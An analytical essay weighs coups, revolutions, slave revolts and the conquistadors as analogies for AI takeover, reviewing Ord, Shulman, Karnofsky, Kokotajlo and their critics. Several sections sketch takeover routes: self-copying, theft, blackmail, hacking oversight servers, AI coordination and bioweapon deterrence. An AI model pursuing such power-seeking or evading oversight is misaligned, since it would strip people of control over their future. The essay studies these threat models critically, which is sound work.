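# Coups and revolutions as analogies for AI takeover: the arguments and their critics

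## What is being compared: coups, revolutions, revolts and AI takeover

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence think that AI systems could one day take control of the world from humanity, and they often use history to make the idea credible. They cite coups, revolutions, slave revolts and foreign conquests, and argue that since people who started with few followers and little money have captured whole countries, an AI system that planned better than any of them might capture more. Critics reply that AI systems differ from human usurpers in ways that undermine the comparison.

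The Bolshevik seizure of power in October 1917 is a typical case. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a January 2026 essay by James Miller, describes how the Bolsheviks, a small and disciplined party, directed the takeover of Petrograd, then the Russian capital, through a body called the Military Revolutionary Committee. They took over telephone exchanges, bridges, railway stations and government buildings, while their newspapers and speakers presented the outcome as the will of the workers. Rival parties failed to respond jointly. Miller argues that an AI with a hold on communications, logistics and official decisions could likewise sideline a far larger number of people who failed to act together. He adds that it would be better at propaganda than the Bolsheviks were, because it could write a different message for each reader.

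### AI takeover and what people would lose by it

An AI takeover would be an event, or a series of events, in which AI systems gained decisive control over the world against people's wishes. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses the term in nearly the same way, for AI systems that actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. The word "actively" excludes two related concerns. One is the AI-enabled coup, the subject of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, in which people seize power and use AI to do the work that human supporters once did. The other is a gradual loss of control, in which AI spreads through so many activities that people can no longer understand or steer their world, even though no AI system set out to seize power.

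Most takeover arguments start from a misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Such a system need not be malicious, and a weak one may do little harm. The worry comes from adding instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, including power. "Power" here means anything that helps many kinds of agent reach many kinds of goal, such as money or control over energy and computing. In the argument Bales sets out, some future systems will choose actions because those actions promote a goal, power helps with most goals, and engineers do not yet know how to make sure that a system's goals include any regard for people. Bales himself guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, but he thinks the possibility is serious enough to ask what would follow if it did.

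An AI takeover would lead to human disempowerment, a lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, with or without extinction. Bales distinguishes three forms. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach also has power over a team, but the players are not disempowered because they have consented and they benefit. Incapacitation takes away people's ability to build decent daily lives, with food, shelter, friends and some purpose. Under disenfranchisement, humanity as a whole loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

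Disenfranchisement is the form that most writers on takeover fear, and no human usurper has ever brought it about. Hitler and Stalin dominated millions of people and killed millions, but Bales counts even a single dictator's whims as human influence over civilisation. Conquered peoples lost control of their societies to other people. Writers can therefore use past seizures of power to explain how power changes hands, but not as examples of human disempowerment.

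### Four ways of taking power

Three questions separate the historical cases: who acted, from what position, and what survived afterwards.

A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, usually with military support, to seize its top offices. Most scholars now follow the definition in Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of how leaders lose office. Under that definition, soldiers or other members of the state elite must try, openly and illegally, to unseat the chief executive. Bloodshed is not necessary. Foreigners may help but may not be the main actors, so the Iranian overthrow of Mohammad Mosaddeq in 1953, which the CIA backed, was a coup, but the Tanzanian army's removal of Uganda's Idi Amin in 1979 was not. Powell and Thyne call a coup successful if the plotters hold power for seven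 days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary, so the 1991 coup that removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days counts as a failure.

Plotters want the state's top offices, so they have every reason to leave the rest of the state working. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explains in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that once people accept the new leaders as a fact, most of what remains is to settle who reports to whom. He also includes a slower kind, the executive coup, in which a leader already in office removes the courts, legislators and other checks one by one, as happened in Venezuela. Powell and Thyne exclude such cases because the person who gains power already holds the office. Hitler's takeover, one of the most popular precedents, is therefore a coup by Davidson's definition but not by Powell and Thyne's, since he was appointed chancellor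 in January 1933 and dismantled the constitution from that office.

A revolution overthrows a regime through mass mobilisation and then changes the political order. Its participants do not need ties to the government, and they rely on their numbers. Powell and Thyne distinguish revolutions from coups only by who takes part, though they grant that the two share many features. The October Revolution of 1917 had features of both. An organised group seized key buildings, as coup plotters do, but it acted from outside the government, had a popular following, and replaced the whole political order.

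In a slave revolt, enslaved people take up arms against their masters. The economy depends on their labour, but they start without rights and usually without weapons. A successful revolt can end the masters' rule, as in Saint-Domingue, where the rising of 1791 led to the independent state of Haiti. Some cases fit two categories. *al-Mamluk Takeover*, an essay that treats medieval Egypt as a precedent for AI, describes slave soldiers whose new sultan, Turanshah, threatened to purge their leaders. They killed him on 2 May 1250, raised his father's widow to the throne and later named a ten-year-old prince as nominal sultan to calm supporters of the old dynasty. They were slaves by origin, but they carried arms at the centre of the state and, like coup plotters, kept its forms in place.

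Foreign conquest comes from outside the society, and what survives it varies more than in the other cases. Miller's examples range from the Norman conquest of England to the British settlement of Australia. After 1066, the Normans reworked landholding, law and church offices so that their own people held power, but the kingdom survived. The British settlers seized the land and treated Aboriginal institutions as negligible.

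Each form gives an AI a different part to play.

| Form | Who acts, and from where | What survives | Part for an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | Officers or officials inside the state | The state, under new leaders | Plotter: a system already at work in government or the armed forces |
| Revolution | A mass movement outside the government | The society, under a new political order | Agitator: a system that wins human followers |
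| Slave revolt | People in bondage whose labour others need | The masters' order if the revolt fails, a society without them if it succeeds | Bonded worker: a system whose owners can switch it off |
| Foreign conquest | An armed force from another society | Anything from a working kingdom to very little | Outsider: a system with unfamiliar abilities and no settled place in society |

Each role has different strengths. A plotter has access, an agitator has a following, a bonded worker does work that others cannot easily do without, and an outsider may have better weapons. A writer who switches between roles can end up giving an AI all of these strengths, though few human usurpers had them all. Some switching is fair, however. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, first treats the AI as an outsider, like the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors,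 and then imagines people with AI advisers fighting people without them, until the advisers become the real rulers. The people who obey those advisers are human proxies, a term for anyone who acts for an AI, knowingly or not.

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 comparisons under five themes, including "alien", "slave" and "usurper of human decision-making authority". "Slave" there means a machine that its owners fully control, which is nearly the opposite of what writers on slave revolts mean. Critics complain that people choose whichever comparison suits their conclusion.

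### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy compares a source case, which people already know something about, with a target case, which they want to learn about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes the form of such an argument roughly as follows.

1. The source resembles the target in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
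3. Therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it.

The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true. Philosophers call the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source for which nobody knows whether the target has a counterpart.

Miller compares the Bolsheviks in Petrograd, the source of the analogy, with a future AI, its target. In the positive analogy, both have tight coordination, a hold on communications and opponents who cannot act together. From these similarities, Miller infers a further one, the capture of the state. The negative analogy covers the differences, since the Bolsheviks were people, with comrades and a place in Russian society. The neutral analogy, which covers features that may or may not be shared, is large because nobody has seen an AI of the kind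 Miller describes.

The similarities in such an argument have to bear on its conclusion, so counting them does not measure its strength. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do. Mary Hesse, who wrote a standard account in 1966, required that the shared features be causally connected with the conclusion in the source, and that the target not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. The encyclopedia considers her causal requirement a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and predicted from them that metal points would attract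 lightning, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction.

Still, Hesse's requirement is useful for thinking about October 1917. If the government fell because the Bolsheviks held the telephone exchanges, then an AI that controlled communications would have the feature that mattered. If it fell because few soldiers were willing to fight for it, the exchanges matter much less, and we have to ask whether soldiers would fight for a human government against an AI.

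The differences between AIs and humans do not by themselves invalidate the comparison. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds between different sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. An AI's lack of a body or a childhood therefore counts against the analogy only if bodies or childhoods help to explain how human usurpers won.

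Analogies also differ in how strong a conclusion they are used to support. Joseph Priestley noted in 1769 that a hollow charged shell has no electrical influence inside it, much as a hollow shell of uniform density exerts no gravity inside it. He proposed that electrical force, like gravity, weakens with the square of the distance. His analogy made the law worth investigating but did not show how probable it was. The encyclopedia advises distinguishing these two kinds of conclusion.

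### What a historical case can be used for

Writers on AI takeover put past cases to four uses, which place quite different demands on the match between source and target.

The least demanding use of a historical case is as an illustration. Petrograd, for example, helps readers picture what "control of communications" might involve. An illustration only has to resemble the claim in the respect under discussion, and it adds no evidence. The blog post *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* likewise argues that stories about risk in general are good for conveying a danger but bad for predicting it, since most are too specific to be probable and their chains of causes are shorter and simpler than real ones.

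An existence proof is a single real case that shows something is possible, though not how often it happens. Kokotajlo uses the conquerors this way. He concludes that it is "occasionally possible" for a small force to conquer large parts of the world quickly, and warns that his cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI. Since one real case is enough, a writer can go looking for it, but has to describe it accurately. If the Bolsheviks won only because war had already broken the Russian state, their success proves only that a small party can take a broken state. Applying a human case to AI also requires a lower-bound premise, the claim that a superhuman AI could do at least what the most successful human power-seekers did. That premise holds only if the AI has, or can find a substitute for, everything the human success depended on.

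Judging how likely a takeover is requires a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how often something happens. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected such classes for catastrophes from superhuman AI, while conceding that such AI is in a real sense unprecedented. Even ordinary coups are hard to count. Powell and Thyne merged fourteen earlier datasets into 2,141 possible events between 1950 and 2006. They checked 1,259 of these individually and rejected about 800, including 171 they could not confirm had happened, 167 that involved no open challenge to the leader, and 153 that were insurgent fighting.

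The count must also include failed attempts. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power and failed because he could not win support throughout the military. A dataset restricted to military plotters would omit him, and Powell and Thyne point out that this restriction probably biases the record towards successes. Even a careful count of human coups would be evidence about AI only if an AI's attempt belonged in the same class, and a sceptic can usually propose another class with a lower rate.

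A model of causes explains why attempts succeed or fail, so that one can ask whether the same causes would apply to an AI. The explanation of the historical case must be right, and each cause in it must have a counterpart in AI takeover, but the list of cases need not be complete and the cases need not closely resemble AI takeover overall. Dia's failure suggests that a civilian plotter needs the army. If that is because soldiers hold the weapons, an AI would also need soldiers, but only until machines held the weapons. A new ruler also needs workers to run the power stations and factories, and so would an AI until it reached self-sufficiency, the ability of AI systems to maintain and extend their own hardware, power supply and supply chains without human labour.

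## The argument that it has been done before

A few people have risen from obscurity to rule large parts of the world, and they did it with ordinary human brains. Several writers on AI risk infer that a far more intelligent AI could do the same. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future.

Ord names Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan twice, for different purposes. The first time, he is answering people who think an AI would need robots to take over. Without robots, an AI can produce only words, pictures and sounds, but Ord thinks these are enough, because the three rulers gained their territories by "using words to convince millions of others" to do the fighting. An AI that could entice or coerce people would not need a body either.

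He returns to the same people to show that a rise on this scale is possible. They went, he writes, "from the power of an individual to a substantial fraction of all global power" because power helped them get what they wanted. He adds that humanity grew from a minor species of fewer than a million to one that controls the future. He concludes that we should assume the same is possible for entities much more intelligent than we are, especially if they can keep backup copies and turn captured money or computers into more copies of themselves.

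Between the two passages Ord sketches a route to power. An AI hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, hijacks millions more machines, steals from bank accounts, and recruits people with the stolen money, blackmail or propaganda. By then it is about as powerful as a well-funded criminal underworld. Ord points out that human hackers and criminals have already done all of these things. None of them went on to rule the world. He calls the last stage more speculative and lists several ways it might go, among them self-improvement, new weapons and the manipulation of world leaders. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan are only partial precedents for this stage, because they rose from little power to a great deal but did not use most of the methods on Ord's list.

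Ord uses the three rulers to show only that a takeover is possible. Elsewhere in the chapter he goes further, writing that we should not expect humanity to win a conflict with AI systems much more intelligent than we are, though he also calls AI the most speculative case for a major risk in his book. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, an extract published by the magazine *Nautilus* in April 2020, the sentence about global power has "entities with human-level intelligence" in place of the rulers' names. The logic is the same, but without the names readers can't check what each rise depended on.

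The researcher Carl Shulman made a narrower claim in a 2023 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Patel asked how misaligned AIs could take over, and suggested that we cannot foresee how they would do it, just as a chess player cannot foresee how a top program will win. Shulman replied that we can still identify the channels open to an AI, such as hacking, robots and deals with human factions. We can then ask how much leverage it would have if it used them at least as well as effective human politicians do, "which we should say is a lower bound". Patel later offered Lyndon Johnson as an example. Johnson convinced Southern conservatives for decades that he was their ally, then did the opposite of what they expected as president.

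Shulman's lower bound is about skill, which is only one part of his scenario. Most of the rest relies on capabilities no politician has had. His AIs hack the servers that run their own oversight, design pandemic weapons, and offer advanced technology to countries that have fallen behind. He is also cautious about persuasion, saying that people resist it a good deal and counting it as one of many tools that might make the difference.

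In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) use a different kind of precedent. Their chapter on why humanity would lose opens with Aztec warriors watching the first Spanish ships approach. One wonders whether the strangers might have a stick that kills whoever they point it at, and a companion scoffs. The chapter then presents an imagined battle between an army from 1825 and one from 2025. Neither example involves usurpers, because both are meant to show that the weaker side may be unable to imagine how it will be beaten.

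They do use existence proofs, but for particular abilities. Some algae are solar-powered factories a few microns across that copy themselves within hours, so physics permits machines of that kind. Security researchers have recovered a phone's secret key by filming a power light, so an AI could do that too. One example already involves an AI. Somebody connected a language model to an X account called @Truth_Terminal, where it asked for money to rent its own server, and the billionaire Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. They add that its holdings later passed $51 million on paper, but grant that most of this would disappear if it started selling. This case needs no inference from humans to machines, but it proves only that some people will give an AI money.

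### The argument in premises

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a short online essay, states the argument in its simplest form: "if he could do it so can an ASI [artificial superintelligence]!" The argument needs quite a few more premises to reach the conclusion that people fear.

1. A few people have risen from little power to rule large parts of the world.
2. They did so with human intelligence, by getting other people to act for them.
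3. A superhuman AI could do at least as much.
4. An AI that could take over a state could go on to take over the world.
5. Therefore an AI takeover is possible.
6. AI systems would try to take over, and would be likely to succeed.
7. A successful takeover would disempower humanity.
8. Therefore AI is likely to disempower humanity.

Ord uses his precedents only to reach the fifth line, and argues separately that AI systems would want power. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, a review by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, also separates seeking power, obtaining it and the resulting catastrophe. Stories about usurpers are mainly relevant to whether AI systems could obtain power.

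### From a gifted human to an AI

The lower-bound premise can mean either that an AI would have at least the ability of the most successful human power-seekers, which is how Shulman uses it, or that an AI would gain at least as much power as they did. The second claim follows from the first only if they succeeded because of their ability.

Suppose a thousand agitators had Lenin's gifts and only one took power, because a lost war had wrecked his country's army at the right moment. An AI with the same gifts, facing the same range of circumstances, would then have about a one in a thousand chance of taking power. If instead almost anyone with Lenin's gifts would have succeeded, a more gifted AI would have excellent prospects. Lenin's success is consistent with both possibilities. To choose between them, we would need to know how similar people fared in calmer times, but writers who cite the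 winners seldom mention these people.

An AI might still need less luck than a person. It could wait decades for a crisis, or run copies of itself in fifty countries and act in whichever one fell into disorder. These advantages over Lenin make the premise more plausible, but we infer them from what we know about software, and no historical case supports them.

The AI would also have to be superhuman at the abilities a takeover requires. Ord recounts that by the 1980s researchers had learned that computers could do calculus and play chess much more easily than they could recognise a cat or pick up an egg. A system might likewise surpass every scientist at science and still be a mediocre judge of whom to trust in a conspiracy.

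People resisting an AI might have other AIs on their side, whereas Genghis Khan's enemies had human advisers, as he did. Shulman responds by assuming that all the AI systems have turned against their makers together. In that case, Patel's hope that AI could help countries verify one another's intentions would fail, because those AIs would be working for the other side. The argument depends heavily on this assumption, and human precedents do not support it.

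### From one state to the world

None of Ord's three rulers took over the world. Hitler conquered most of Europe and then lost to a coalition of other states. Stalin ruled one superpower but faced another, and most of humanity lived outside Genghis Khan's empire when he died. These cases show that one person can gain a very large share of the world's power, but an AI takeover means decisive control over all of it.

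Controlling the world is also a different task from controlling a country. Someone who seizes a capital may inherit one army and one civil service. The world has many armies under separate commands, and each country seized gives the remaining governments more reason to unite against whoever seized it. Taking over one country is therefore weak evidence about whether the same person could go on to control the world.

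Ord's other precedent, the rise of humanity, did extend to the whole planet. But nobody planned it, it took a very long time, and no rival species understood what was happening or organised against it. Hitler had a plan and succeeded within a lifetime, but he never controlled the world. Neither case was a fast, planned takeover of the whole world against opponents who could see it coming, which is what an AI takeover would have to be.

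Shulman tries to address this gap by describing how a takeover might happen. AI systems that had escaped control in the leading country could offer technology to a government that was falling behind, in return for robot factories and server farms. That government might refuse, but it would know that another might accept. The AIs could also threaten governments with biological weapons. The Soviet Union employed something like 50,000 people on such weapons, and Shulman expects AIs with far better science to do much more, enough to deter attacks on their servers as a nuclear power deters attacks on its territory. Patel doubts that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, though he thinks one might do it unknowingly if the AI posed as a human group.

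This is a reason to think that control could spread from one country to the next. It depends on rivalry among governments, on weapons that don't yet exist in the form Shulman describes, and on AIs that keep cooperating with each other. A sceptic can dispute any of these assumptions and still accept the historical facts about Hitler and Stalin.

### From possible to likely

One success proves that something can be done, no matter how many people tried. Suppose historians had found five people who rose from nothing to rule an empire. The table shows what would follow if 50 people had tried and if 5,000 had. The last two rows assume that later attempts succeed at the same rate and do not affect one another.

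| | Five successes in 50 attempts | Five successes in 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Refutes "it cannot happen" | Yes | Yes |
| Success rate | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one success in 10 new attempts | 65% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one success in 100 new attempts | Over 99.9% | About 10% |

The last two rows use the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of new attempts. Both histories show equally well that success is possible, but an eventual success is almost certain at one history's success rate and fairly unlikely at the other's, even after a hundred attempts.

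If 5,000 people had tried, the same formula gives a probability of about 99.3% that at least one would succeed at a success rate of 0.1%, and makes it almost certain at a rate of 10%. We would expect a famous usurper at either rate, so the existence of one hardly helps us decide between them.

Even a reliable success rate for human attempts would be hard to apply to AI, because AI attempts would not be independent. If many copies of one system shared a flaw, people who caught the first might catch them all, and developers could tighten their controls after a failed attempt. But a system that studied earlier failures could avoid repeating them. Whether repeated attempts would make a takeover nearly certain depends on whether developers or AI systems learn faster from failures.

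Writers who think takeover is likely therefore need other evidence. Ord cites a 2016 survey in which half the AI researchers put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-term outcome at 5% or more. The survey is old and measures opinion, but it is at least evidence about AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the case for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises that readers can doubt separately. The first is that building the relevant systems will be possible and affordable.

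Shulman also says that if an outcome is quite likely, it should not be very hard to sketch rough, coherent ways it could happen. If nobody could sketch one, that would count against a high probability. Being able to sketch one tells us less, because people can also write coherent stories about unlikely events.

Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident than Ord. They are "very very sure" that a superintelligence could beat humanity in a fight, even from fairly limited resources. One of their reasons is that unfamiliar technology has usually come as a surprise when groups at different technological levels met. That is a claim about frequency, so supporting it requires counting the cases where the better-armed side lost. Patel raised two such cases with Shulman, the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Shulman replied that in both wars the Americans could destroy any fixed position,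 but failed to suppress the insurgents because they fought under ethical, legal and reputational limits. He argued that an AI could watch individuals through billions of phones and might not observe such limits. His answer may be right, but he reached it by explaining why the weaker side won and asking whether the cause would recur, not just by listing precedents.

### From great power to human disempowerment

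Even a dictator's victory leaves human beings in charge. Human disempowerment also has to be lasting, but human rulers grow old, and the power of Ord's three rulers did not last. Hitler's regime collapsed after twelve years, Stalin died in office and his successors denounced him, and Genghis Khan's descendants divided his empire.

Ord answers this with a feature that his examples lack, the "effective immortality" that backup copies would give an AI. This is a reasonable point about software, but it means that the examples of Hitler and Stalin don't support the most alarming part of his conclusion, that humanity would have permanently given up control of its future. He does not claim that extinction would necessarily follow, and he allows that with luck people might get a decent future, although others would have chosen it for them.

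An AI could also gain great power without disempowering humanity. One that ran a country through its human officials would rely on them much as a dictator does, and they might turn on it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would not kill the people who run its power plants while it still needed them. They expect it to replace those people with machines, because people are slow, make mistakes and could switch it off. If an AI did not replace the people it relied on, its power might look much like that of a powerful person.

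### When people mistake an analogy for an argument

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on vague theory illustrated with "lengthy parables and analogies". Matthew Barnett had made a broader complaint in 2024 about comparisons of AI to things such as aliens, viruses and nuclear weapons. He wrote that people keep mistaking these analogies for arguments and come away thinking they have a credible model of how AI will behave, when nobody has one. He also thought that writers choose analogies selectively. One researcher had compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which might maul you when it grows up, and Barnett asked why the comparison should not be to a golden retriever. He granted that the chimpanzee analogy shows misalignment to be logically possible, but saw no reason to prefer it as a guide to what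 is plausible.

The same objection applies to usurpers. Someone who cites Stalin could as easily cite the many able officials who served a ruler all their lives and never tried to replace him. Since both kinds of people have existed, examples of either don't show which an AI would resemble. Barnett wanted people to rely much less on analogies and to give detailed arguments about AI itself. If they used past cases to estimate a rate, he wanted them to look for every relevant case, including those that don't support their argument.

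One of several people who replied to him agreed that analogies are weak evidence, ranking below models and reference classes, but thought people should remain free to use them and to answer them with counter-analogies. In this view, analogies and reference classes differ only in degree. If an opponent can easily propose another class that is just as natural, the supposed reference class is really an analogy. Human coups are a fairly uncontroversial reference class for predicting the next human coup, but a very controversial one for predicting an AI coup.

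Another reply was that an analogy can fairly make one specific point even when the two things are otherwise very different. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and nobody objects that fields and strings differ in other ways. Others doubted that anyone can avoid analogies entirely. Barnett had described future AIs as "born directly into our society", and a critic pointed out that this makes readers think of children. Barnett answered that he had meant the passage as an evocative picture and had labelled it as one.

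The defence of the specific point seems right, and it supports some of Ord's use of history. He cites three rulers to show that someone can gain enormous power by acting through other people, and it does not matter for that point that the rulers were human. The differences between humans and AI start to matter when a writer uses the same rulers to suggest that an AI would probably try to take power, or would probably succeed.

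### An argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky had already made roughly the kind of case Barnett asked for in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He sets aside motive and supposes that people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He also supposes that each system is only about as capable as a human who works remotely from a computer, so his argument doesn't require any AI to be a gifted politician.

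Karnofsky starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Whoever trains one can then use the same computers to run many copies, and the number follows from a simple division:

copies running for a year = computing used in training ÷ computing one copy uses in a year

Karnofsky estimates that there could be several hundred million copies, using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assuming that human-level AI arrives around 2036. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and about 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it, so their number might soon reach billions. An 80,000 Hours interview with him, *Holden Karnofsky how AI could take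 over the world*, raises the possibility of tens or hundreds of billions, which would in a sense make machines the majority of the world's population.

The calculation doesn't depend on how lucky the Bolsheviks were in 1917, and readers can check it in a way they can't check an appeal to Stalin. If running a copy took ten times as much computing as he assumes, for example, there would be tens of millions of copies, still more than ten times the number of people in the US armed forces. Better measurements of the computing each copy needs would change the result by a known amount.

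But the number of copies does not by itself establish how much power they would have. Unlike soldiers, who have weapons, the copies would begin on servers that people could unplug. Karnofsky replies that they could find somewhere safe to operate, an "AI headquarters". They might recruit people to rent property for them, deceive a company about what its own machines were doing, defend some territory with drones they already operated, or strike a deal with a government. Human allies are thus only one of several routes in his account, whereas the usurpers could not do without them. He also argues that AI systems in different hands would not keep each other in check if they were willing to coordinate against us, but he assumes this coordination from the start.

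Usurpers fit poorly with an argument from numbers, since they ruled populations that vastly outnumbered them. Stalin's subjects could have removed him if enough of them had acted together. Hundreds of millions of AI copies would be just as ineffective if each waited for the others, though copies of a single system might predict each other's actions more easily. Karnofsky uses civil wars and revolutions to explain why people might get too little warning. He writes that a discontented population mostly avoids isolated, hopeless attacks on its government until it sees a chance to band together and win.

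## The conquistadors as a test case

Karnofsky's AI systems win because there are so many of them, whereas the Spaniards who conquered Mexico and Peru were very few. Kokotajlo's 2020 essay about these conquests is the most fully argued use of a historical precedent in the literature on AI takeover. He discusses Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander who captured ports around the Indian Ocean. All three were foreign conquerors, so none of them carried out a coup, but Cortés and Pizarro each took a ruler hostage and, in the usual account, governed through him. In that respect they resemble plotters who seize a state's top offices while everyone below keeps obeying.

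### Three small forces

Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, over 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés picked up local allies on his way to the city, where he seized the emperor, Montezuma, in his own palace. His expedition was illegal, and a Spanish force twice its size soon landed to arrest him. He defeated it and added the survivors to his army. In mid-1520 the city rose against the Spaniards and drove them out. Cortés began the final assault in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Kokotajlo puts the defending army at 80,000 to 300,000.

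Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca empire was larger than the Aztec one, but it was going through a civil war and an epidemic. Pizarro got a meeting with the emperor, Atahualpa, by promising that he came in peace, then killed the emperor's retinue and took him captive. For months he gave the Incas orders through his prisoner. After killing Atahualpa, the Spaniards ruled through puppets, chiefly Manco Inca. Manco escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the capital.

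Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers. Between 1506 and 1513 he carried out a plan to seize the ports that controlled the Indian Ocean trade, against opponents who also had gunpowder and sometimes had more cannons than he did. He did not try to govern whole empires.

### Conquest without superior resources

In the comments under his essay, Kokotajlo said he was answering some researchers who held that nobody could take over the world without first having more power than the rest of the world combined. On this view, a conqueror would have to start out as something like China or the United States, or else outgrow everyone. Kokotajlo later called this the China argument: China is far more capable than any single person and still can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be more capable by an even wider margin. His counterexample is the conquistadors. Cortés landed with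 about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan, which also controlled a larger empire of vassal states.

Kokotajlo thinks such victories had two causes. One was technology, including steel armour, horses, gunpowder and better ships. He doesn't think it was enough, since armoured men could still be killed and gunpowder ran short. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and going home. They would have known the country much better than Cortés did, but Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered Mexico.

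The other cause he proposes is strategic and diplomatic skill. The conquistadors knew whom to recruit, which promises they could break and which outrages people would tolerate. He attributes this skill to experience. The Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, while the people they attacked had never dealt with such invaders.

From the three conquests Kokotajlo draws four lessons, each with a counterpart for AI.

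1. A conqueror can start with a tiny share of the world's resources. An AI would not need to begin with the power of a large country.
2. A modest lead in technology and skill can be enough. An AI might manage with better software for drones, cyberattacks and propaganda, and no new physical inventions.
3. A conqueror can start out knowing very little. Cortés had heard rumours of a rich empire and learned the rest as he went, and an AI that had broken out of its training environment might do the same.
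4. The conquerors can be at odds with one another. Pizarro fought a civil war against other Spaniards during the conquest of Peru, so AI systems might defeat humanity while competing among themselves.

The fourth lesson has the weakest support. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited the Spaniards' quarrels the way the Spaniards exploited local ones. He answers that the reason was partly skill but "mostly other things", which he doesn't identify. Without knowing what held the Spaniards together, we can't tell whether rival AIs would have it too.

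He also answers the charge that he picked convenient cases. Three such conquerors came from one small region within a few decades, which is hard to put down to luck. He had not heard of Afonso when he started writing, and found him by looking for a third case that he expected to exist. This reply is fair, but it covers only the successes. A reader of his follow-up post, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, told him to look at the failures as well. The Portuguese achieved nothing of note in Japan at that time and even less in China. The Spaniards also had much more trouble with the Maya, whom the reader thought more resilient because they were already fragmented. Today's world is also fragmented, with many governments and no single ruler for an invader to capture.

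### The dispute over disease

Matthew Barnett, who later objected to AI analogies in general, disputed Kokotajlo's explanation soon after the essay appeared. He argued that disease was the main cause of the American conquests, because Europeans had some immunity to smallpox, measles and influenza and Native Americans had none. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which set off the civil war that Pizarro found. Barnett also pointed to Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases as Europeans. Europeans conquered little of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas.

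Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso at all, and that if illness had kept Europeans out of Africa, then Africa was not a place where their technology and skill had failed. His main reply was that a conquest helped by disease is still almost as surprising. If a small force with a slight advantage takes over a region 10,000 times its size after disease has removed 90% of the region's strength, it has still beaten an opponent 1,000 times stronger than itself.

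Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people stops working as a society. Its chain of command collapses, so it loses far more than 90% of its power. He could imagine an Inca expedition taking Madrid if nine in ten Spaniards had just died. Another reader suggested that for Barnett the loss of power would be something like 99.9%. A simple formula shows how the two positions differ:

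strength left = share of people who survive × share of their ability to act together that survives

Kokotajlo in effect sets the second term at 1, so a tenth of the strength remains and the odds fall from 10,000:1 to 1,000:1. If the second term is a hundredth, only a thousandth of the strength remains and the odds fall to 10:1, which horses and steel might well overcome. Disease would then explain most of the conquest, and the conquest would be weak evidence about how much a small advantage can achieve.

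Both men assumed a 90% loss for the sake of argument, but Kokotajlo later noted that the loss at the time was probably nearer half, with later epidemics adding to it. Weapons and Warfare's *Tenochtitlán, June 30, 1521*, a popular account, puts the loss in Mexico at 40% in one year. The order of events also supports Kokotajlo's argument, because Cortés had entered Tenochtitlan and won over his most important allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs. Disease cannot explain that early success, though it may explain how Cortés recovered after the Aztecs drove him out of the city.

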